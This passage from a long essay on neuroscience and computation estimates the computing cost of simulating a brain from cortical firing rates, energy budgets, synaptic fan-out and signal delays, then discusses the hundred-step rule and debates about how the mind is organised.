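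The more serious problem is that imitating a device can take far more computation than doing its job. Simulating the current through every transistor in a pocket calculator might take billions of operations to reproduce a single addition. Beniaguev, Segev and London trained their networks to reproduce the cell's firing in detail, but nobody knows how much of that detail a brain uses when it recognises a face or finishes a sentence.

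The comparison gives a very different answer in the other direction. An artificial unit can multiply two seven-digit numbers exactly in far less than a microsecond. A person doing the same calculation in their head uses a great many neurons for a minute or more and often gets it wrong, so by that test one artificial unit is worth a vast number of biological neurons. Since either kind of unit can be worth many of the other, depending on the test, the comparison gives no usable rate for converting brains into computing time.

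The result does mean that replacing a cortical cell with a single voltage may discard behaviour that matters. To keep that behaviour, a simulation could replace each update with a pass through seven layers. This would mainly increase the total work, because it multiplies the number of units by hundreds but the chain of dependent steps by only seven. With enough processors, and a microsecond per layer, the ideal time for the running example would rise from one millisecond to seven.

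### The running example with different units

Keeping the 1,000 time steps and the one microsecond per update, the serial times are as follows.

| Units counted | Number of units | Serial time for one second of activity | Relative to the whole brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons in the cortex | 16 billion | 185 days | 0.19 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion | 2.7 years | 1 |
| Synapses in the whole brain | 10^14 | 3,170 years | about 1,160 |

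Counting neurons in the cerebellum and the rest of the brain, as well as the cortex, multiplies the estimated time by about 5.4. Counting synapses instead of neurons multiplies it by another 1,160, so the time in the last row is 6,250 times that in the first. If the brain has 10^15 synapses, the time in the last row becomes 31,700 years.

The estimate in the synapse row is higher than the 317 years derived from the University of Manchester's figures because those counted only spikes arriving at connections. Here every synapse is updated every millisecond, even if no spike has reached it.

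Changing the unit from neurons to synapses requires measuring t, the time per unit, again. Most of the jump in the estimate comes from keeping t the same. Judging by Izhikevich's run, a microsecond was about right for updating a neuron together with its share of the synapses. Allowing a microsecond for each synapse makes the estimate for the same work about a thousand times longer. A simple synaptic update may need only a multiplication and an addition. If a processor can do that in a nanosecond, the 10^14 synapses take 10^8 seconds, or 3.2 years, which is close to the figure for neurons.

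If every unit had its own processor, all three rows would ideally take one millisecond, because the number of time steps hasn't changed. Adding up each neuron's inputs would require extra rounds on top of that.

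## How many neurons are active at once

The serial estimate leaves out how active a brain is. In the human cortex, the average neuron probably fires about once a second or less, and only a small share can fire fast at the same time. Activity affects how much work a simulation has to do, since every spike must reach thousands of other cells, but a program still can't skip the quiet neurons.

### An estimate from the cortex's fuel supply

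Nobody can record from every neuron in a living human cortex, so Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, calculated the average firing rate from energy use. Cells run on ATP, a molecule they make mostly from glucose. Dividing the ATP available to the cortex for spikes by the ATP one spike uses gives the number of spikes.

1. The cortex has a surface of about 190,000 square millimetres and is 2.5 millimetres thick, so it weighs about 475 grams. Scans show that each gram uses 0.40 micromoles of glucose a minute. At 30 ATP molecules per glucose molecule, the whole cortex gets 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules a minute.

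2. Electrical signals let sodium into a cell and potassium out, and pumps in the cell's membrane have to move them back. A drug that stops these pumps cuts energy use by about half, so the pumps get 1.7 × 10^21 molecules a minute.

3. The pumps also work in silent cells, because the membrane leaks. Keeping all the neurons and glia at their resting voltage takes 1.3 × 10^21 molecules, which leaves about 3.9 × 10^20 a minute for spikes.

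4. Undoing the sodium and potassium flows from one spike takes 2.2 × 10^9 molecules. More than half of that goes on the currents that the spike sets off in the receiving cells.

With 19 billion neurons in the cortex, the result is

3.9 × 10^20 / 60 = 6.5 × 10^18 ATP molecules per second

6.5 × 10^18 / (2.2 × 10^9 × 1.9 × 10^10) ≈ 0.16 spikes per neuron per second

or one spike every six seconds. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) retraces these steps and treats the 2.2 billion as a small slip, because Lennie elsewhere puts the cost of a spike at 2.4 billion. The two figures are in fact consistent. The larger one includes releasing and recycling the chemical transmitter, about 9 per cent of the total, which he doesn't charge to the pumps.

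### What share can fire strongly

An average of 0.16 spikes per second could mean that every neuron fires occasionally, or that a few fire rapidly while the rest are silent. Lennie counted ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 per second, as a strong signal. Since 50 / 0.16 is about 312, the energy supply can support a strong signal in one of every 312 neurons, or about 60 million at a time. This assumes that all the other neurons are silent, so the real share is smaller.

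The number of neurons active at once depends heavily on the length of the time window. At an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, about 3 million of the 19 billion neurons fire in any given millisecond, or one in 6,250. Over a whole second, up to 16 per cent could fire, if none fired more than once. The percentage of the brain that is active therefore means little without a time window and a firing rate.

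The brain's total energy use hardly changes with mental effort, so higher activity in one region must be offset by lower activity in others. When a person goes from darkness to a flickering pattern, glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about half. According to Lennie, that increase would supply enough energy for strong firing in one neuron in 63 if the cells had been silent before, and one in 25 if they had already been firing three times a second. He thought the first case more likely. If even 3 per cent of the neurons in each active region fired strongly, less than a tenth of the cortex could be active at once.

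Neuroscientists use the term sparse coding for this kind of arrangement, in which a small fraction of the neurons represents any one thing. Lennie cites two earlier energy models in which the most energy-efficient fraction is between 1 and 4 per cent. *Balanced Excitatory and Inhibitory Synaptic Currents Promote Efficient Coding and Metabolic Efficiency* points out that sparse firing also lets each spike carry more information, because a rare spike is more surprising than a common one.

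### How far the estimate could be off

In a supplement to the paper, Lennie changed his assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Average spikes per neuron per second |
| --- | --- |
| Pumps use 40% of the energy, not 50% | 0.02 |
| 20% of spikes fail at a synapse, not 50% | 0.12 |
| None (best estimate) | 0.16 |
| Neurons half as densely packed | 0.23 |
| Axons and dendrites 25% thicker | 0.26 |
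| Pumps use 60% of the energy | 0.30 |
| Glucose use 50% higher | 0.51 |

He concluded that no single uncertainty has a large effect, but the change in the first row lowers the estimate eightfold. The estimate is sensitive to the pumps' share because the energy left for spikes is the small difference between two larger numbers, 1.7 and 1.3, so a modest error in either changes it a lot. His broader conclusion is better supported. When he combined several assumptions that all reduce the energy each spike uses or increase the energy available, the average was still only 0.94.

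Later work lowered the estimate of how much energy a spike uses. Lennie scaled up an energy budget for the rat by David Attwell and Simon Laughlin, who had assumed, from measurements on squid, that a spike lets in four times the minimum amount of sodium. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, replaced the factor of four with 1.24, measured in mammalian cortex. This reduced the electrical pulse's share of signalling energy in the rat cortex from 47 to 21 per cent. With a similar correction, *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* raises the estimated average firing rate that the rat cortex's energy supply can support from 4 to 6.8 spikes per second.

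The correction changes the human figure less. In the human energy budget, synapses account for most of the energy a spike uses, so cutting the energy of the pulse to 1.24/4 of its old value raises the average only from 0.16 to about 0.22. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review, agrees that the old budgets overestimated the energy used by spikes, but adds that they may have underestimated the energy needed to recycle the packets that hold transmitter, which would lower the average.

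I find the scaling from rat to human harder to judge.

Lennie calculated that a spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in a human neuron as in a rat's, because the human neuron has longer branches and more synapses. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 per cent across six species of rodents and primates, including humans, although neuroscientists had expected neurons in larger brains to use more. A fixed budget means that human neurons fire less often than a rat's if their spikes do use more energy, but they could fire about as often if not, and her result doesn't show which is true.

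To bound the error in the estimate, AI Impacts supposes that essentially all of the brain's energy goes to signalling, which would raise the estimate about eightfold, to 1.3 spikes per second. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives a much higher figure of 9.6 spikes per second as the most that the cortex's energy permits. It cites recorded averages in support, but these range from 1.88 in mice to 12.87 in macaques, which exceeds the supposed maximum. The recordings also come from electrodes, which tend to pick up the most active neurons.

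### What electrodes pick up

Average firing rates recorded in people are often 3 to 25 times Lennie's estimate from energy use. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus, often made in patients, frequently average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second, and some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 or more during a task.

Part of the gap probably comes from which cells electrodes record. An electrode detects a neuron by its spikes, so a cell that stays silent throughout the session is left out of the average. An article in Nautilus, a popular science magazine, reports that electrodes for a long time picked up only the most active 3 to 20 per cent of cells. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* acknowledges that its data have the same bias towards large, fast-firing neurons.

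The bias can be large because firing rates are so unequal. *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* (2025) notes that they often follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms form a bell curve. Most neurons are then quiet and a few are very busy. Suppose the median neuron fires once a second and one neuron in six fires more than five times a second. If the rates are lognormal, the average is 3.7 spikes per second, and the busiest sixth produces nearly three-quarters of all spikes. An electrode that detected only that sixth would measure an average of about 17 spikes per second.

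Energy limits also make it hard to apply the higher recorded averages to the whole cortex. On Lennie's best estimates, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would need more energy than the entire brain normally uses. Even when he assumes that spikes use less energy, the average could reach only 3.1. The true average could still be several times 0.16, so timing estimates should use a range of rates, such as 0.16 to 1 spike per second, with 4 as a high case.

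### The cost of one simulated second

Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, a review of simulation methods, distinguish two kinds of program. A clock-driven simulation updates every neuron at every tick of a clock. An event-driven simulation updates a neuron only when it sends or receives a spike. Some programs combine the two, updating neurons by the clock but doing work at a synapse only when a spike arrives there. For such a program, the cost of one simulated second is

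cost = N × u × c1 + N × r × K × c2

where N is the number of neurons, u the updates per neuron, r the average number of spikes per neuron per second, and K the fan-out, the number of synapses that one neuron's spike reaches. The cost of one update is c1, and the cost of one synaptic event, the delivery of one spike through one synapse, is c2. Brette and colleagues give the same formula in other symbols, and *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) divides the cost in the same way. The first term is the serial estimate, and the second is the part that depends on activity.

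This estimate uses the cortex's 16 billion neurons and a fan-out of 7,000 synapses per neuron. That fan-out is on the low side, since the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives 164 trillion synapses for the neocortex, or about 10,000 per neuron, and Lennie used 17,500. The number of synaptic events rises in proportion to the fan-out. The estimate also assumes that more active neurons have as many synapses as less active ones, which may not be true.

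As in the running example, c1 is one microsecond. *SpikeAid* (2026), a paper on a hearing-aid program, follows the rules of an Intel competition and counts one neuron update as ten synaptic operations, which would make c2 a tenth of a microsecond. That ratio describes energy use on Intel's Loihi chips, so applying it to time on an ordinary processor is only an illustration. With a time step of one millisecond, every row below has 1.6 × 10^13 neuron updates, which take 185 days.

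| Activity | Synaptic operations in one second | Serial time, including neuron updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.16 spikes per neuron per second | 1.8 × 10^13 | 206 days |
| 1 spike per second | 1.1 × 10^14 | 315 days |
| 4 spikes per second | 4.5 × 10^14 | 1.9 years |
| Every synapse updated every millisecond | 1.1 × 10^17 | 355 years |

The choice of program affects the total more than the uncertainty about firing rates does. Raising the firing rate from 0.16 to 1 spike per second increases the total by about half, while updating every synapse every millisecond multiplies it by more than 600. The middle column spans 10^13 to 10^17, close to the range of operations per second that Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, considered plausibly sufficient to match the brain's performance.

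The computation in the last row is usually avoidable. After a spike arrives, its effect on the receiving cell fades. If the effects of 7,000 synapses all fade by the same percentage each millisecond, their total fades by that percentage too. A program can therefore keep one running total per neuron, shrink it once per step, and add to it when a spike arrives. Brette and colleagues show that this is mathematically equivalent to tracking each synapse separately. The method fails where inputs don't simply add up, as with the NMDA receptors that made the detailed cortical cell so hard to imitate.

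A shorter time step raises only the first term. With a time step of a tenth of a millisecond, one spike per second and 10,000 synapses per neuron, the number of updates equals the number of synaptic events. Since an update typically takes much more computation than a delivery, Brette and colleagues expect updating to take up most of the time here. The cortex seems to divide its energy very differently, as Levy and Calvert (2021) report in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*.

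Researchers count synaptic events in simulation runs. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, a model of a local cortical circuit produced about 223 million spikes in 15 minutes of biological time. With an average fan-out of 3,880, that makes 8.6 × 10^11 synaptic events, or just under a billion per biological second. Even at the low firing rate Lennie estimated, the whole cortex would have almost 19,000 times as many each second.

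Activity has much less effect on the time an ideal parallel machine needs. With a processor for every neuron, the 1,000 time steps still run in order whether the neurons are firing or silent. Low firing rates shorten each step slightly. A neuron with 7,000 inputs, each firing 0.16 times per second, receives about one spike per millisecond on average, so its processor rarely has to add up thousands of inputs at once.

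### Why a simulation can't count only the active neurons

If one neuron in 312 is strongly active, the other 311 are still doing something, so dividing N by 312 underestimates the computation. That division leaves 51 million cortical neurons and cuts the time one processor needs for the neuron updates in one second of activity from 185 days to 14 hours.

At the rates above, a silent neuron still receives about 1,120 spikes every second, and the voltage they leave it with determines whether the next few inputs will make it fire. A different set of neurons will also be firing strongly a second later, so a program that simulated only the 51 million doing so now would soon lack the neurons needed to pass the signal on.

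This is also why event-driven simulation saves less than one might expect. A clock-driven program updates each neuron 1,000 times a second, while a purely event-driven one would update it about 1,120 times, once for each arriving spike. With 10,000 inputs firing three times a second, a spike arrives roughly every 0.03 milliseconds, according to *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*. Synapses are handled by event and neurons by clock because spikes are rare at any one synapse but constant for the neuron as a whole.

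The program also can't simulate only the neurons that will fire, because they aren't known in advance. A conventional event-driven program finds the next neuron to fire by checking all of them, and then moves every neuron forward to that moment. *SparseProp* (2023) identifies this as the bottleneck in large networks. At Lennie's rate, the cortex produces 2.6 billion spikes a second, so checking 16 billion neurons for each spike would take 4 × 10^19 checks per simulated second, over two million times the number of clock-driven updates. *SparseProp* avoids the search by keeping the neurons in order of how soon they will fire. The computation per spike then grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons instead of the number itself, but the program still has to keep track of every neuron.

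Silence can also carry information. Suppose one neuron fires for red light, another fires for green, and both fire for yellow. A cell that receives input from both can distinguish red from yellow only because the second neuron is silent for red. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. A neuron that fires 0.16 times a second has about a 3 per cent chance of firing in a given 200 milliseconds, so a spike carries about 5 bits and a silence only 0.05. But silences are so common that they supply about a fifth of the information in the neuron's output.

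A silence carries much more information in a busy neuron. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* gives a baseline of about 25 spikes per second for cells in the primary auditory cortex. If those spikes came at random, less than 1 per cent of 200-millisecond periods would contain no spikes, and such a gap would carry about 7 bits. These bit counts are upper limits, because other cells may not be able to use every gap.

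Skipping idle neurons could save the most computation in the cerebellum. Most of its neurons are granule cells, which each have only about four excitatory inputs according to Howarth and colleagues, compared with thousands for a cortical cell. If each input carried ten spikes a second, a granule cell would need 40 updates a second, one per arriving spike, instead of 1,000, one per clock tick. An event-driven program could then skip about 96 per cent of the updates for most of the brain's neurons while still simulating all of them.

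## Uneven connections and signal delays

The formula for how much computation a simulation needs uses one fan-out, K, for every neuron, and the estimates so far have set it at 7,000 synapses. Real neurons can have a small fraction of that number or more than thirty times as many. Their spikes also travel from a fraction of a millimetre to ten centimetres or more, at speeds that differ by a factor of 200. Uneven fan-out changes how much work a simulation has to do, and the resulting differences in delay make it hard to define one step of a brain's activity.

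### Fan-out from cell to cell

To map synapses, researchers cut brain tissue into thousands of very thin slices, photograph each with an electron microscope, and use software to trace the fibres from slice to slice. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for about a cubic millimetre of cortex, which surgeons had removed from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach diseased tissue underneath. The sample contained 16,087 neurons and about 150 million synapses, or some 9,300 per neuron, close to the averages used so far. But it was only 0.17 millimetres thick, so many axons extended beyond it.

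Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, reconstructed a thicker block from one mouse, containing more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses. Software often loses track of thin axons, so people have to correct and extend them by hand. The team had done this, to varying degrees, for 1,433 neurons.

Neurons that release dopamine have some of the largest fan-outs. A rat has about 12,000 of them in the substantia nigra, a region of the midbrain, and they connect to most of the striatum, a much larger structure involved in movement. *Living on the edge with too many mouths to feed* estimates the synapses per cell from the number of neurons in each region and how they connect. *Habitual behavior and dopamine cell vulnerability in Parkinson disease* gives that estimate alongside one for dopamine cells in a neighbouring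 region.

| Neuron | Synapses made by its axon | How researchers got the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inhibitory neurons, mouse visual cortex | 99 to 14,019, average 2,754 | Tracing within the block |
| Excitatory neuron with the longest traced axon, mouse visual cortex | 2,483 | Tracing within the block |
| Dopamine neuron, ventral tegmental area, rodent | 12,351 to 29,644 | Estimate |
| Dopamine neuron, substantia nigra, rat | 102,165 to 245,103 | Estimate |

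The figure for the excitatory neuron is probably too low, because such cells often send branches to distant parts of the brain and the block cuts these off. The figures for dopamine neurons may be even higher in people. A human striatum has about 316 times the volume of a rat's but only 32 times as many dopamine neurons supplying it, so each neuron covers about ten times the volume. If the synapses are as dense as in the rat, one human dopamine neuron makes between 1 million and 2.5 million of them. All 382,000 of these neurons would together account for less than 1 per cent of the brain's synapses, so they add little to the total work, but a processor simulating one would have to deliver far more spikes than other processors.

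### A few strong connections among many weak ones

An axon usually makes only one synapse on each target cell. In the human sample, Shapson-Coe and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent of connections between an axon and a target cell had one synapse, 3 per cent had two, and fewer than 0.1 per cent had four or more. When they corrected the reconstruction of one excitatory cell's axon by hand, they found 397 targets. Of these, 72 per cent received one synapse and nearly all the rest received two to four, but one inhibitory neuron received 53.

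Chance doesn't explain such pairings well. The researchers simulated axons that made as many synapses as the real ones, but at random on any branches within reach. Strong pairings were rarer in the simulation than in the actual tissue.

How common strong pairings are is less certain. Of 2,743 neurons with at least 3,000 incoming synapses in the sample, 39 per cent had at least one input of seven or more synapses, but this count comes from uncorrected tracing. The software can miss a strong pairing by cutting an axon in two, or create a false one by joining two axons. In the mouse data, *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* attributes about 97 per cent of more than 10,000 apparent pairings with four or more synapses to such false joins. Epilepsy or its treatment may also have altered the human tissue.

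A program can often treat several synapses between the same two cells as one stronger connection and deliver a single event. This would save only about 4 per cent of synaptic events by the software's count, but a third or more for the axon corrected by hand.

### Why multiplying averages can mislead

The total number of synaptic events depends on whether the neurons that fire most also have the most synapses. Let r and K now stand for a single neuron's firing rate and fan-out, and E for the average over all neurons. Then the average number of synaptic events per neuron per second is

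E[rK] = E[r] × E[K] + cov(r, K)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if neurons that fire faster tend to have more synapses, and negative if they tend to have fewer. Multiplying the average rate by the average fan-out omits this term.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of neurons fire five times a second and have 20,000 synapses each, while the other 90 per cent fire once every two seconds and have 5,000 each.

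Average rate: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 spikes per second

Average fan-out: 0.1 × 20,000 + 0.9 × 5,000 = 6,500 synapses

Product of the averages: 0.95 × 6,500 = 6,175 events per second

Actual average: 0.1 × 5 × 20,000 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 12,250 events per second

The product of the averages is about half the true figure, and the difference of 6,075 events is the covariance. The busy tenth of the neurons produces over 80 per cent of the events. For the cortex's 16 billion neurons, at a tenth of a microsecond per event, one processor would take 227 days to deliver the spikes from one second of activity, instead of the 114 days estimated from the averages. Adding 185 days for neuron updates brings the total to 412 days instead of 299.

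This is an extreme case, because fan-out rises in perfect step with firing rate. A more general form of the equation separates the strength of the relationship from the amount of variation:

E[rK] = E[r] × E[K] × (1 + ρ × CV(r) × CV(K))

Here ρ is the correlation between rate and fan-out, from −1 to 1, and CV is the standard deviation divided by the average. In the example, ρ is 1 and the two CVs are 1.42 and 0.69, so the expression in brackets equals 1.98. If ρ were 0.2 and the CVs were unchanged, it would be about 1.2.

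### Do busier neurons have more synapses?

The evidence is mixed, and none of it compares firing rates with complete counts of a neuron's synapses. Yassin, Benedetti and colleagues (2010), in *An Embedded Subnetwork of Highly Active Neurons in the Neocortex*, studied mice whose neurons glow green after a period of high activity. In living animals, the glowing cells fired about 2.5 times as often as neighbours that didn't glow. The researchers also stimulated cells in slices of cortex and looked for responses in others nearby, finding connections in 6 of 58 tests between two glowing cells and in none of the 104 tests of other pairings in these mice. That fits with busy neurons having more synapses, but six connections are very few, and busy cells could connect preferentially to each other without having more synapses overall.

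*Activity labeling in vivo using CaMPARI2 reveals intrinsic and synaptic differences* (2021) found that the busier excitatory cells in layer 4 of the mouse cortex were more excitable than quiet ones and received stronger excitation from their neighbours. But they were no more likely than quiet cells to connect to one another locally, and their local output was no stronger.

Other researchers infer connections from patterns of activity instead of looking at synapses. *Multiplex Networks of Cortical and Hippocampal Neurons Revealed at Different Timescales* reports that faster-firing cells had more connections, especially over short timescales. In the hippocampus and neighbouring cortex of anaesthetised animals, *Dynamic core-periphery structure of information sharing networks in entorhinal cortex and hippocampus* found a weak correlation in the opposite direction (−0.14). In young zebrafish,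 *High activity and high functional connectivity are mutually exclusive* found no neurons that were both highly active and highly connected. These results are weak evidence about fan-out, because two neurons can fire in related patterns when a third drives both.

Differences between cell types could matter more. Inhibitory neurons fire faster than excitatory ones, as *Inhibitory neurons exhibit high controlling ability in the cortical microconnectome* confirms, but the mouse block can't show which type has the greater fan-out because so many excitatory axons extend beyond it.

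The evidence doesn't justify assuming a strong correlation, or even a positive one. With the variation in the invented example, a correlation of −0.14 would lower the number of events by 14 per cent, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the average firing rate.

### How many connections apart two neurons are

If each neuron connected to 7,000 others at random, a signal could reach almost the whole cortex in three hops. The first hop would reach 7,000 neurons and the second up to 49 million. The third would provide 343 billion connections, an average of about 21 for each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons, and only about eight neurons would receive none by chance. Some synapses share the same target, which reduces the reach, but even with 1.5 synapses per target, three hops would provide an average of about six connections per neuron.

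*Self-organization of in vitro neuronal assemblies drives to complex network topology* notes that neurons are more likely to connect to nearby cells than to distant ones. Long axons take up space, and according to the review *The fractal brain*, the need to keep wiring short leaves the cortex very tightly packed.

Nearby connections form clusters too. In *Highly Nonrandom Features of Synaptic Connectivity in Local Cortical Circuits*, Song, Sjöström and colleagues (2005) made several hundred recordings in the rat visual cortex, each from four cells at a time. Two-way connections and several tightly linked three-cell patterns were more common than in a random network. In the mouse block, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* found that neurons with similar responses preferentially connect to one another, even across layers and areas. A neuron's targets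 therefore share many targets, so each further hop reaches fewer new cells than in a random network.

If no axon reached further than a millimetre, three hops could reach at most 1.1 million neurons at the human sample's density of about 16,000 per cubic millimetre. That is less than 0.01% of the cortex's neurons. Crossing ten centimetres would take at least a hundred hops. A single long-range axon covers that distance in one hop, so even a small number of them greatly shortens paths. Typical paths across the cortex are probably much closer to three hops than to a hundred, but the human sample contains only about a millionth of the cortex's neurons, far too few to measure typical path lengths.

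Even where a path connects two neurons, a spike may not get through. In the connected pairs that Yassin and colleagues tested, one spike raised the receiving cell's voltage by an average of about one millivolt, a small fraction of what the cell needs to fire. Many spikes have no effect because the synapse releases no transmitter. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* calculates an average release probability of 0.45 for the rat visual cortex, where an earlier energy budget had assumed 0.25. At these probabilities, a three-hop path with one synapse per hop would release transmitter at all three synapses only 2 to 9 per cent of the time, even if every cell along it fired.

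### How long a spike takes to arrive

Spikes travel along axons at about 0.5 to 100 metres per second, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *How the brain keeps time*. Axons are leaky, so a spike would die out along the way if the membrane didn't regenerate it at intervals. Each regeneration takes a little time, so spikes travel faster in thick axons and those with an insulating layer called myelin, which need fewer regenerations.

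| Conduction speed | Delay over 1 millimetre | Delay over 10 centimetres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 metres per second | 2 milliseconds | 200 milliseconds |
| 1 metre per second | 1 millisecond | 100 milliseconds |
| 10 metres per second | 0.1 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds |
| 100 metres per second | 0.01 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |

A chemical synapse adds another 1 to 5 milliseconds. This can be most of the delay between neighbouring cells, but it is only a small part of the delay over ten centimetres of slow axon.

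One spike can also arrive at different targets at very different times. *Complete morphologies of basal forebrain cholinergic neurons in the mouse* estimates that human neurons of one widely branching type average 107 metres of axon in the cortex. That total includes every branch, so no spike travels the full length along a single path, but targets on short branches receive the spike well before those on long ones.

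These delays take up time in a brain but add little work to a simulation. With one-millisecond steps, a program can store a spike and deliver it 10 or 100 steps later. Simulators can also use the delay to exchange spikes between processors less often. Adding the travel times of all the spikes to the serial estimate would be a mistake, because billions of spikes travel at once.

Delays limit how many times signals can go back and forth. If two neurons ten centimetres apart exchange spikes at one metre per second, at most ten spikes, each sent in response to the last, can cross between them in a second. Two neurons a millimetre apart, with the same conduction speed and a one-millisecond synapse, could exchange up to 500. The real numbers would be lower, because the receiving cell also needs time to build up to a spike.

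### Why there is no single clock

Most computer processors have a central clock that sends out regular pulses, and the pulses must be far enough apart for even the slowest circuit to finish one operation before the next pulse. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences essay argues that a brain could hardly work this way, because a timing signal might take many tens of milliseconds to reach distant regions and would reach nearby ones much sooner.

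Neurons could share a common rhythm despite fixed differences in when signals arrive. But if every neuron had to wait for spikes crossing ten centimetres at one metre per second, the whole brain would be limited to fewer than ten steps a second. The auditory nerve can respond to a sound within a few milliseconds, whereas the retina takes tens of milliseconds to respond to light, so a rhythm slow enough for the retina would waste much of the auditory nerve's speed.

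The essay suggests that the brain may instead coordinate its parts as computers on a network do. Each part would proceed when messages arrive and send back some form of acknowledgement. Connections between brain areas usually run in both directions, and some neurons keep firing after a stimulus has gone, which could hold a message until another area is ready for it. The proposal is based on analogy, and according to the essay, brains may use clock-like timing in some circumstances or a method nobody has thought of.

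The argument against a single clock for the whole brain is based on the signal delays, not on that proposal. The delays also mean that neural steps have no common duration. A spike to a neighbouring cell and a spike across the brain each count as one step, but the first may take two milliseconds and the second a hundred. The 1,000 steps in the running example are ticks of the program's clock, and a brain has no single clock for counting its steps.

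## How many steps must follow one another in an act of thought

Researchers estimate how many dependent steps an act of thought contains by dividing the time a person takes over a task by the time one neuron takes to respond. For quick acts such as naming a picture, the estimate is between 25 and 500 steps, and the usual round figure is 100. Slower acts such as mental arithmetic take far more.

### The hundred-step rule

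The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard put this argument forward in 1982, and Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, set it out again. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron's basic computing speed is a few milliseconds. At five milliseconds a step,

500 milliseconds / 5 milliseconds = 100 steps

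The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks and were much less general. Feldman and colleagues treated the hundred-step limit as a major constraint on any model of behaviour. The rule limits only the steps that follow one another. In a hundred steps, 86 billion neurons can produce up to 8.6 trillion responses, which would take a single processor 100 days to compute at one microsecond each.

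A brain could shorten its chains of steps by giving every possible answer its own neuron, but it would soon run out of neurons. Feldman and colleagues give the example of detecting lines. The retina sends signals from more than a million cells, and a separate neuron for each line joining two of a million points would take 500 billion neurons, about six times as many as the brain has. One neuron can also send another only a few bits at a time, so it can't transmit a complicated description in a single step.

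Their example of a method that works within these limits is a network for the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see as a cube facing one way and then, suddenly, the other. The network has 26 units and 138 links. Some units represent the position of a corner, some represent which of two corners is closer, and two represent the cube as a whole. Units that fit the same view of the cube strengthen each other, while units that fit conflicting views suppress each other. Every unit keeps adjusting to its neighbours until the network settles on one view, and the interpretations of corners and distances all change together.

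Networks of this kind are called connectionist models because their knowledge lies in the connections between units. In *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, Thomas and McClelland (2022) trace the approach partly to the observation that large, densely connected networks can solve some complex tasks in a modest number of sequential steps.

### How long one step takes

The figure of 100 steps assumes that each step takes five milliseconds. A spike lasts one or two milliseconds, so one millisecond is about the shortest plausible step. A cell that must gather input from many others before it fires may need 10 or 20 milliseconds.

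| Time per step | Steps in 500 milliseconds | Steps in 150 milliseconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 millisecond | 500 | 150 |
| 2 milliseconds | 250 | 75 |
| 5 milliseconds | 100 | 30 |
| 10 milliseconds | 50 | 15 |
| 20 milliseconds | 25 | 7 |

Even these figures are too high, because signals take part of the half-second to travel from the eye to the cortex and from the cortex to the muscles.

Authors who quote the rule disagree on the time per step. In his lecture notes, the philosopher Ron Mallon allows a neuron 100 to 1,000 changes of state per second. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn use "tens of milliseconds" per step for tasks that may take considerably less than a second. They still arrive at about 100 steps, although their figures should give well below 100.

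Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, on Read the Sequences, starts from firing rates. He writes that most neurons fire 10 to 20 times a second and none much above 200, so no mental operation can involve more than 100 spikes one after another. But a firing rate is a poor guide to the length of a step, because the chain runs through different neurons and each one only has to respond to the spikes reaching it. A neuron that fires ten times a second leaves 100 milliseconds between its own spikes. If every step took that long, a person would have only five steps in which to name a picture.

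Yudkowsky then guesses that most human cognition consists of cache lookups, in which the brain retrieves stored results instead of working them out again. Lookup shortens the chain of steps. Someone who has learned that seven eights are 56 doesn't need to make six additions. But it uses a lot of memory. A table of every product of two seven-digit numbers would have 8.1 × 10^13 entries, nearly as many as the brain has synapses, and each entry would be 13 or 14 digits long. The hundred-step rule also allows methods other than lookup. The Necker cube network works out a consistent view from the links between its units, without storing an answer for every drawing. Yudkowsky's guess may be right, but the rule alone only weakly supports it.

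### Does the rule constrain theories of the mind?

In the 1980s the rule became part of a dispute about what thinking is. On the classical view, thinking is applying rules to structured symbols, much as a logic program does. Connectionists argued that such programs need far more steps than the rule allows. Fodor and Pylyshyn, who defended the classical view in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), replied that the rule applies only to how a brain implements thinking. In their view, it rules out only the absurd idea that brains run programs the way electronic computers do.

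They illustrated the difference with the VAX, a common computer of the period. Most VAX programs were serial, but the hardware was in a sense massively parallel, because electrical activity ran through almost the whole machine at once and every use of memory sent pulses through a large share of the memory registers. Whether a process is serial therefore depends on the level at which we describe it. A system that uses symbols need not be serial either, since it could apply many rules at the same time.

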